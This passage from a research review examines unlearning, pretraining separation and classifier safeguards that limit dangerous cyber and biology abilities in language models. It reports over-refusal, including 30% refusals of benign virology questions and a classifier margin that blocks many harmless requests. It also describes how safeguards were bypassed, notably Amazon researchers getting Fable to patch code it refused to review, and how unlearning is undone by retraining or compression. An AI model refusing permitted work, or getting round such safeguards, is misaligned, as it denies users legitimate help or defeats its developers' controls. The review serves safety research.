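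Token Inoculation did modestly better than the unlearning method RMU on multiple-choice questions. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Token Inoculation lowered the WMDP biology score from 79.2% to 17.9%, and RMU lowered it to 22.9%. Scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong. The average general-knowledge score fell from 79.7% to 74.2% with Token Inoculation and to 72.7% with RMU. Refusal training without the marked answers lowered the biology score to 1.9%, but it also lowered the general-knowledge average to 47.9%.

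The differences were larger when the model had to write its own answers. The table shows percentages of responses. A response is "actionable" if at least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous detail in it.

| Version of the model | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: actionable | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
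| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| Refusal training only | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |

The unlearned model almost never refused. It gave wrong answers instead, and some of them still contained dangerous detail. A multiple-choice test would count those answers as successful forgetting.

Token Inoculation still refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, a serious flaw in a method meant to refuse selectively. Its lead over RMU on correct virology answers is also small, at about eight of 166 questions in a single run of each method. To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct hazardous answers in the training data. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs, which moderately supports the explanation. A cybersecurity version also did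 better than the alternatives, but this result, too, is for the subject as a whole.

The marked material need not be a whole subject. A developer could mark the passages that explain how to turn a flaw into an exploit and leave the analysis of the flaw unmarked. This raises the same sorting problem as data filtering, though an error might do less harm, since the model still learns from a passage marked by mistake. The method suits only models that users reach through the developer's service. Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who hold the weights, because the weights still contain everything the model learned.

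### Redirecting activations, and what an average can hide

Turani, Parraga and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (May 2026). They sort the forget set into clusters of similar documents and record the average activations for each cluster. When a request arrives, a small separate model compares it with the clusters. If nothing matches, the main model runs normally. If there is a match, the method takes the forget direction, subtracts the part it shares with the retain set, and turns the activations at an early layer away from what remains. The turn keeps the magnitude of the activation vector constant, which lets the later layers keep working.

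On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP cyber score from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU lowered the two scores to 28.20% and 57.50%. By the same calculation as for Gemma, a version of Zephyr-7B that had lost only dangerous knowledge should score about 28% on WMDP cyber. The score of 26.47% may therefore reflect some loss of harmless knowledge, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

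The fall of 0.85 points on MMLU could hide a large loss in computer security, which is only one of the benchmark's 57 subjects. If a model's computer security score fell from 70% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and nothing else changed, the average over subjects would fall by 45 ÷ 57, or about 0.8 points. A slight loss in every subject could produce the same fall. With RMU, a one-point loss on Zephyr-7B concealed the sharp drop in computer security. Even the computer security score is a poor measure of practical defensive skill, because a model could become much worse at finding flaws in source code and still pass an exam on security concepts.

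The comparison step also works by topic, because the small model that performs it learned to place texts on the same topic close together, whatever their wording. An analysis of a flaw and an exploit for that flaw share a topic, so the method would probably redirect both. To separate them, it would need a comparison that detects what the user wants done, which is close to what a safety classifier does.

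### Does the forgetting last?

Li and colleagues found some early evidence that RMU's effect was durable. After unlearning, simple tools for reading knowledge out of a model's activations did little better than chance. An automated attack that got answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. But they cautioned that RMU may hide knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers.

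The caution was justified. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which a small amount of further training restored what a model had supposedly forgotten, and Kale and Harris cite work that largely undid RMU. This matters most for open-weight models. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were much more resistant to such retraining.

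Unlearning can also fail without an attacker. Developers and users often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, and 4-bit compression rounds each parameter to one of 16 values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) found that typical unlearning methods change each parameter by 47 to 828 times less than the smallest gap between those values. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.0500 and 0.0508. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.05010 to 0.05011, compression still rounds it to 0.0500, which erases the change.

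Their proposed repair, MANSU, first traces which parts of the model contribute most to answers on the forget set and confines its changes to about 3% of the parameters. Within those parts, it leaves alone the parameters that matter most for the retain set. Finally, it enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. The table gives WMDP accuracy in percent for some of the worst failures and for the repair.

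| Method, model and subject | Original | After unlearning | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 76.3 | 26.0 | 31.0 |
| SimNPO, Qwen-3-8B, cyber | 53.7 | 27.0 | 40.3 |
| GU+SimNPO, Qwen-3-8B, cyber | 53.7 | 33.3 | 44.3 |
| MANSU, Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 76.3 | 43.0 | 39.0 |
| MANSU, Llama-3.1-8B, cyber | 47.7 | 32.3 | 31.3 |
| MANSU, Qwen-3-8B, cyber | 53.7 | 49.7 | 46.4 |

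In the second and third rows, which are extreme cases, compression restored about half of what the model had lost. Across six existing methods, two models and three WMDP subjects, accuracy rose by less than 4 points in 32 of 36 combinations, and in some it fell. Rounding therefore can't be erasing every change. One possible reason is that even a tiny shift changes the rounded values of the few parameters right beside a rounding boundary, and these changes add up in a model with billions of parameters.

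MANSU's forgetting survived compression in every test, but there was often less of it. On Qwen's cyber questions, the model lost only 4 points before compression. MMLU also understated the method's damage. On Llama, unlearning cyber knowledge lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the score on the questions that the method was supposed to protect by 8.6 points. For biology, the losses were 3 and 24 points. The original model's scores on the forget and retain questions are identical in each subject, so it is unclear how different the two sets are. If they are very similar, the larger losses are less surprising, but then the method has failed to separate closely related knowledge, as a single-stage restriction requires.

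The repair deals only with compression. Sadhu and colleagues do not show that MANSU withstands deliberate retraining.

### Rebuilding a harmful skill from harmless parts

Even perfect and permanent removal of the forget set might not be enough. Barez and colleagues argue that a model can recombine the harmless knowledge it keeps to recover an ability it was supposed to lose. They contrast this with privacy, where the aim is to delete specific records. A person's address is a single fact that can't be inferred from the rest of the model's knowledge, whereas an ability such as attacking software draws on many pieces of knowledge, most of them ordinary. Removing one route to a harmful result may also lead the model to another.

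This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it applies to some kinds of knowledge more than others. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* evidently did not infer the missing facts from the biology they retained. Kimi K3.1 Pro's high exploit score after filtering fits the argument better, though pretraining may also explain it.

Unlearning a single stage is the hardest case for a developer, because the retain set deliberately includes the abilities that stage depends on. To write an exploit, a model needs to understand the flaw, know how the program uses memory, write code and learn from failed attempts, and defenders want the model to keep all of those abilities. Unlearning a whole subject removes at least some of them.

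### The missing experiment

These unlearning experiments, from RMU in 2024 to the methods of 2026, removed knowledge of a subject or the harmful uses of a concept, then tested general knowledge or benign uses. None removed exploitation and then measured discovery, so they don't show how much flaw-finding ability a model would keep if it lost the ability to write exploits.

The materials for such an experiment mostly exist, since *CyberDualEval* already tests each flaw phase by phase. A researcher could use exploits for some flaws as the forget set and analyses and repairs of those flaws as the retain set, then test the model on other flaws. Li and colleagues have also released a computing retain set they built but did not use. In the tests, the model would have to perform the tasks rather than choose among four answers, and refusals would have to be counted separately from failed attempts.

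The researcher would need to compare the model that unlearned one stage with the original, to measure the loss at each stage, and with a model that has unlearned cybersecurity as a whole until its exploit score is equally low. If both unlearned models were equally bad at finding flaws, targeting one stage would have gained nothing. If the single-stage model found many more flaws, the researcher could compress it and train it further to see whether its exploit score stayed low.

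## Why shared internal structure causes collateral damage

Unlearning's unintended damage tends to fall on knowledge close to the target. RMU, for example, left a model's knowledge of college biology intact but hurt its knowledge of virology. The usual explanation is entanglement, which means that the target and nearby knowledge share internal structure. If this is right, a developer could reduce the damage by training a model that stores the two separately, or by avoiding the shared structure when changing the weights.

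### A picture with two directions

Suppose the activations for a text were a list of two numbers instead of thousands. We can then draw each text as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and texts the model treats alike have arrows pointing in similar directions. A later layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so activations (h₁, h₂) and weights (w₁, w₂) give a score of w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. Say the model handles a text well only if this score is high.

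Unlearning makes the model worse at exploits by subtracting the exploit text's activations, (0.8, 0.6), from the weights, because a change in that direction lowers the exploit's score fastest. The same change also shifts every other text's score, in proportion to how much that text's activations overlap with the exploit's.

| Text | Activations | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit | (0.8, 0.6) | −1 |
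| Analysing a flaw | (1, 0) | −0.8 |
| A poem | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

The flaw analysis loses 80% as much as the exploit, although it was not in the forget set. The poem loses nothing because its arrow is at a right angle to the exploit's. The developer could train on flaw analyses afterwards to restore their score, but adding (1, 0) back to the weights also raises the exploit's score by 0.8. This may be why Li and colleagues found that a retain set too similar to the forget set brought back the knowledge they were removing.

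Real models show the same overlap. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) compared the weight changes for different facts. Unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by removing the fact, but also by removing the meaning of "capital", which damages the model's predictions for every sentence about capitals.

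Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, derived a formula for the damage in a simple case, a linear model that unlearns one example by gradient ascent. Compared with a model retrained without that example, the extra squared error on a kept example is approximately

c × σ² × (x_kept · x_forgotten)²

Here x_kept and x_forgotten are the two examples' arrows, the dot stands for their overlap, σ² is the noise in the data, and c is the same for every kept example. The overlap is squared because the error is squared, so a kept example with an overlap of 0.4 is damaged a quarter as much as one with an overlap of 0.8.

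Dolgova and Stich also analysed a method that trains on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. In their simplified setting, the method could fully restore performance on the retain set but still leave errors on new examples that overlap with the forgotten ones. If language models behave similarly, a retain set of old flaw analyses might preserve those analyses but still leave the model worse at analysing new flaws, which is what defenders need it to do.

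The pattern is less clear in language models. For *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made 100 small forget sets from Wikipedia passages on ten topics and unlearned each one separately. In one test, they used gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 percentage points for the unlearned passages, 3.6 points for other passages on the same topic, and 2.9 points for other topics. The damage reached other topics partly because gradient ascent uses no retain set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found more damage to kept examples close to the forget set, and proposes training most on those.

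Entanglement may also explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Sondej and Yang found that forgetting survived further training if it happened before the model's error on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Most of the forgetting after that point was reversible. They argue that this later forgetting works by breaking shared directions, which training on almost any related text can repair.

### Reserving part of the network

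Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) tries to keep knowledge separate from the start of training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Beyond Data Filtering*. A gradient contains the correction that a training example would make to each parameter, and masking sets some of those corrections to zero. The developer reserves a small part of the network for one subject and treats the training texts in three ways:

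- Texts labelled as belonging to the subject pass through the whole network but correct only the reserved part.
- A sample of other texts passes through with the reserved part switched off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
- The remaining texts train the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes whatever they had learned.

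Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

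The table gives each method's "compute penalty". A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same performance with 38% less computing.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they used the freed training time to learn it. SGTM removed the most biology. An ordinary model would need 1% of the computing to match SGTM's knowledge of biology, and 4–5% to match that of the filtered models. But SGTM also removed much more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the weak filter did, so a developer who mainly wants to keep medical knowledge might reasonably prefer the weak filter.

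SGTM removed biology knowledge about as durably as filtering did. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on biology again until it matched an ordinary model, which took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after the weak filter, and 350 after either SGTM or the strict filter.

SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Once the part of the model reserved for Spanish had begun to specialise, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part too. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. However, English and Spanish are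 much easier to tell apart than two kinds of security writing.

### The same approach in larger models

A model with 254 million parameters is too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities, so Shilov and colleagues could measure only how well it predicted text. Two later projects used larger models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with a separate removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the effect grew with model size. The modules did better than filtering when half the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues still warn that where harmful and useful capabilities overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

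Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to already trained models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They worked with three open-weight mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Their method, REX, adds new experts, trains them on hazardous text while the old experts train on general text, and then deletes the new ones. A light application of RMU then removes some of the hazardous knowledge that remains.

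On Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion parameters, REX lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. After further training on ordinary instructions that excluded life-science material, the score rose only to 42.8%. RMU alone lowered it to 44.1%, and the same training brought it back to 78.3%. REX was less durable on Intern-S2, where the score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

Scores in neighbouring subjects fell here too. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by 5.2 points. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the fall, although they contain 15% of the questions. For Qwen3.5, this implies a loss of at least about 20 points in those subjects (5.2 × 0.57 ÷ 0.15).

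### Six models with graded separation

None of these results proves that entanglement causes the damage. The model might lose medical knowledge for another reason, such as that knowledge including rarer facts that any change to the weights would disturb. Earlier studies compared different data or different unlearning methods on the same model, so the data or the method could have caused the differences they found. A direct test has to keep the data and the method the same and change how entangled the model is.

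In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They used SGTM only to separate biology from other knowledge, so they did not delete the reserved part afterwards.

To check that SGTM had separated biology from other subjects, they took 1,024 texts from each of three groups: biology, neighbouring subjects (medicine, chemistry and environmental science) and everything else. They averaged each text's final-layer activations and measured how far apart the groups were. By all three distance measures they used, biology was further from the other groups in models with more SGTM. Most of the change came between the 40% and 60% models, so the six models fall into a more entangled set and a more separated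 set.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent makes the model worse at biology text, especially where it was most confident, and trains it on other text at the same time.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on the other text while pushing the parameters as a whole away from their original values.
- RMU uses biology text as its forget set and the other text as its retain set.

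They tried four to six settings of each method, with five runs per setting, and compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology text. At that level, the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability. The retain cost is how much the loss on the other text rose.

| Unlearning method | Retain cost in the most separated models | Cost in neighbouring subjects |
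|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent. With weight divergence regularization, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With RMU, collateral damage differed fourfold, but the amounts were very small, about a hundredth of those from weight divergence regularization, and the 20% model did as well as the separated group.

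The neighbouring subjects matter most for dual-use capabilities, and they were the hardest case. They lie closest to biology, and none of the methods protected them by training on them. SGTM had also separated them from biology only about two-thirds as much as it had separated general knowledge. Separation clearly helped these subjects under only one of the three methods. The damage from RMU may have been too small to reveal an order, so its unclear result doesn't show that separation is useless with RMU.

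Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone, because SGTM may have changed other properties of the models too. One likely candidate is where biology knowledge is stored, since SGTM concentrates it in a reserved part of the network. Knowledge stored in one place might be easier to remove whether or not its activations overlap with those of other knowledge. Another is how much biology the models knew before any deletion. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with SGTM throughout was already poor at biology by then, with a compute penalty of 85%. The most separated models in Wybitul and colleagues' study may also have started with less biology knowledge. The study measures each model against its own starting point, which only partly corrects for this.

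Even so, this is the best evidence that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage, since the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout. It also shows that the damage depends partly on the model, so a developer might be able to reduce it during training, before choosing an unlearning method.

### Protecting a direction

Most developers already have a model and can't choose how entangled it is. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) leaves the entanglement in place and restricts which directions a weight change can affect. Ronchetti (2026) describes it in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*.

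The method starts with harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Ronchetti took 2,076 of these from ConceptGuard, the set of paired harmful and harmless texts, and recorded the activations they produced at the layers to be changed. A standard calculation then finds the few directions that account for most of those activations, usually 95% of their squared size. These directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, form the columns of a matrix V. The projection is

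P = I − VVᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves every list of numbers unchanged, and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying activations by P deletes the part that lies along the protected directions. If W is a layer's original weights and ΔW is the change that unlearning would make, OBU uses

W_new = W + ΔW P

Suppose a harmless request has activations h that lie entirely within the protected directions. Then h is some mixture of V's columns, h = Vc, where c lists the amount of each. Because VᵀV = I,

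P h = Vc − V(VᵀV)c = Vc − Vc = 0

and so W_new h = W h. The layer gives exactly the same output as before, however large ΔW is.

In the two-number example, protecting flaw analysis means protecting the direction (1, 0), so P turns the planned change of (0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6).

| Text | Ordinary change | Projected change | Projected, about 2.8 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit | −1 | −0.36 | −1 |
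| Analysing a flaw | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A poem | 0 | −0.48 | −1.33 |

Flaw analysis is now protected, but the change weakens the exploit only about a third as much. If the developer enlarges the change to compensate, it damages the poem, because the calibration examples included no poems. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so a change can avoid many more directions at once. In a sample of 100 harmless requests, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions in the last quarter of the layers. But the guarantee covers only what the calibration examples span, and even for those examples it leaves out the remaining 5% of the squared size.

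### OBU's uneven results

Ronchetti tested OBU on four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Its main version trains a small add-on to make the model worse at predicting passages about cyberattacks, and applies P to all of the add-on's inputs. The table gives percentages before and after.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
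| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

After OBU, Qwen stopped answering most harmful requests but lost hardly any of the knowledge that WMDP tests. Ronchetti concludes that OBU mainly steers a model toward refusing. This also explains why SmolLM, which almost never refused before treatment, did not start refusing afterward. In Ronchetti's stress tests, the treated Qwen model's rate of answering harmful requests rose again to between 10% and 16%.

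Granite is the only model whose WMDP cyber score fell substantially, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, collapsed too. This is consistent with the mathematics, because MMLU covers far more subjects than the calibration requests did. Protecting more directions in Granite preserved more of its MMLU score, but also more of its WMDP score.

All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the harmless requests that Ronchetti had held back for testing, but this measure counts wrong answers as well as right ones. Granite scored 99.8% despite losing 20 points on MMLU. A version of Qwen trained without the projection also showed no drop, so the measure can't show that the projection protected anything. Ronchetti also did not compare OBU with RMU or other published unlearning methods.

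### From subjects to stages

The same geometry applies to any two skills, whether they are subjects or stages. If a developer tries to remove exploit writing, the damage to flaw analysis should depend on how much the two overlap. None of these experiments measured that overlap. They removed whole subjects, such as biology or cybersecurity, or trained against general text about cyberattacks.

The losses SGTM caused in the neighbouring subjects of medicine and chemistry are the closest guide to how much flaw analysis would lose. Its loss may be larger, because a flaw analysis probably has more in common with an exploit for the same flaw than medicine has with biology.

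Stages also depend on each other in a way that subjects often don't. Suppose a developer used SGTM to reserve part of a network for exploits. While learning from exploit texts, the reserved part could draw on what the rest of the network had learned about memory, code and flaws, so it would mainly learn what exploit writing adds to that. Deleting the reserved part would leave flaw analysis intact, but it would remove the ability to write exploits only if exploit writing adds a lot. If it adds little, most of that ability would remain, much as Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its ability after filtering. A developer who checked only for collateral damage would count both cases as successes.

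SGTM's tolerance for missing labels could help with documents that are hard to sort by stage. But the same effect might draw knowledge from unlabelled flaw analyses into the reserved part of the model, and the developer would then delete it along with the knowledge of exploits.

Researchers could estimate the overlap without training a new model by running an existing one on all three phases of *CyberDualEval* and applying Wybitul and colleagues' distance measures to its activations. They would have to allow for format, since an analysis is mostly prose and an exploit is mostly code, and the model may separate them for that reason alone. The benchmark can also check the correctness of answers for 190 analyses, 125 proofs of concept and 86 exploits, so researchers could test whether a larger distance leads to less damage.

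Ronchetti's test comes closest to separating harmful from harmless requests within one subject, because it pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Qwen learned to treat the two differently while keeping nearly all its knowledge of both. Because that knowledge remains in the model, this would offer little protection if the weights were open.

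## Blocking one stage with classifiers

A developer who can't remove exploit writing from a model without damaging flaw analysis can leave the model unchanged and use safety classifiers, which run outside it, to control what reaches the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations Anthropic has approved. Any skill Mythos shows is therefore probably present in Fable's weights too, and the safeguards determine how much of it a user can access.

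### Between the user and the model

Anthropic's classifiers are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes two steps for Fable 5. A probe first screens the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, then a classifier examines any flagged traffic and makes the final decision. This resembles the two-step filters for training data. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated.

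When the classifiers block a request, Fable notifies the user, and an older model usually answers instead. With Fable 5.2, this fallback model is Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 review memory, search results and files as well as the user's messages, so material the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Defenders are especially likely to run into this because their files often contain attackers' code.

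Flaw analysis and exploit writing can share all their internal structure in the model without causing a problem for classifiers, because the developer removes neither capability. Within weeks, the developer can also change which requests are blocked, without retraining the main model. But the stages can still be hard to separate, because the classifier has to recognise which stage a request belongs to, and requests for different stages can look alike.

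### Fable's four categories

In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; hiding from security software; taking stolen data out of a network | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
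| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Writing secure code; fixing simple or already identified flaws; analysing logs | Allow |

The categories roughly follow the stages of an attack. The prohibited list covers most of the later stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, such as delivering malware, controlling compromised machines and destroying data. Exploitation falls under high-risk dual use, and much of reconnaissance under low-risk.

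Anthropic prohibits some actions because they help attackers far more than defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, including ways of evading detection, but it blocks them because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. For high-risk dual use, it says that legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can't establish either from the text of a request, so Fable 5 refuses these requests whether they are legitimate or harmful.

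None of the four lists of examples mentions proofs of concept. A small program that crashes a server could be used to check a repair, which is benign, or to develop an exploit, which is high-risk.

### Two kinds of flaw finding

Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can sometimes build one from a public report or a patch. It divides discovery by how hard a flaw is to find. It wants to allow most flaw finding, since defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds and responsibly discloses a flaw, but not the discovery of very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. If many available models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable find and fix it too.

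The dividing line within discovery therefore depends on uplift. It moves over time, because a flaw that only Fable can find today becomes low-risk once other models can find it too. Moonshot used a similar relative standard when it decided how much hacking ability to leave in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Two figures give a rough idea of how much vulnerability discovery is restricted. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found were missed by every other frontier model the firm tested.

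Both figures come through Anthropic, but they suggest that other models can find most of what Mythos finds. The rest could still matter a great deal to a careful defender. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Pogorelec says that each round of work with Claude models has left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox, and that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results at finding them. In code that weaker models have already searched, most of the remaining flaws may be ones that only the strongest model can find.

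This line is hard for a classifier to apply. A user who submits a file for checking may not know whether it contains an easy flaw, a hard one or none, and a classifier can't determine this from the request. A classifier that runs after the model answers must estimate whether other models would have found the same flaw.

Anthropic also offers Claude Security, which avoids part of this problem. It scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they are fixed. Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining Anthropic's cybersecurity verification programme. A scanning tool can let customers use the strongest model to find vulnerabilities without giving them an open-ended assistant they could ask for exploits.

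### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin. A request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe.

Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous each request is and blocks those above a cut-off. In some period, it receives 1,000 requests for exploits and 100,000 for ordinary security work. Lowering the cut-off creates a margin of safety by also blocking requests with somewhat lower scores.

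| Cut-off | Exploit requests missed | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Without a margin | 100 (10%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| With a margin | 10 (1%) | 15,000 (15%) |

The margin blocks 90 more exploit requests and 13,000 more ordinary ones, or about 144 ordinary requests for each exploit request. The ratio is this high because ordinary requests are much more common, but a developer might still accept it if a single exploit could do enough damage.

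The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks are narrow. With a wide margin, a narrow jailbreak may give access only to requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor in this sense.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who never mention security or biology, so the rate was probably much higher among security professionals.

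Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic again chose a wide margin because the model was better at cyber tasks, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

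Fable 5.2, in November, cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% in early testing, according to Pogorelec. If both reductions applied to the same users, 100 blocks under Fable 5 would have become 40 under 5.1 and 16 under 5.2. The overall reduction is probably smaller because the first one applied only to some users.

Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, so the change seems to affect mostly related requests that are borderline or harmless. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The number of blocks can't confirm this, because it would fall whether the classifiers had become more accurate or Anthropic had loosened them.

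The biology classifiers work the same way but cover a much wider area. Biology blocks fell by about 40% with Fable 5.2, yet the model still refuses most biology research tasks.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, but limited Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Within days, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised the matter with the White House.

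On 12 June, the government placed export controls on both models. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even when that person is in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as writing that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem so that Fable could return. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she describes the government's response as far out of line with what the researchers had found. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to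 withdraw the controls.

The decision may have been partly political. Kahn cites an unnamed source who suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a political opponent, had inflamed tensions and might have contributed to the controls.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

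### Can a model fix a flaw without finding it?

Moussouris objected to the idea that Anthropic could block flaw finding and still allow repairs. As Kahn describes her account, Amazon's researchers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it produced patches. To write a patch, it had to find the flaw, and an attacker could read the patch to see where the flaw was.

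She concluded that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that attempts to fix it would only make the model worse for defence. Defenders need a model that can repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm that it works. She considers this the most valuable thing AI can do for defensive security.

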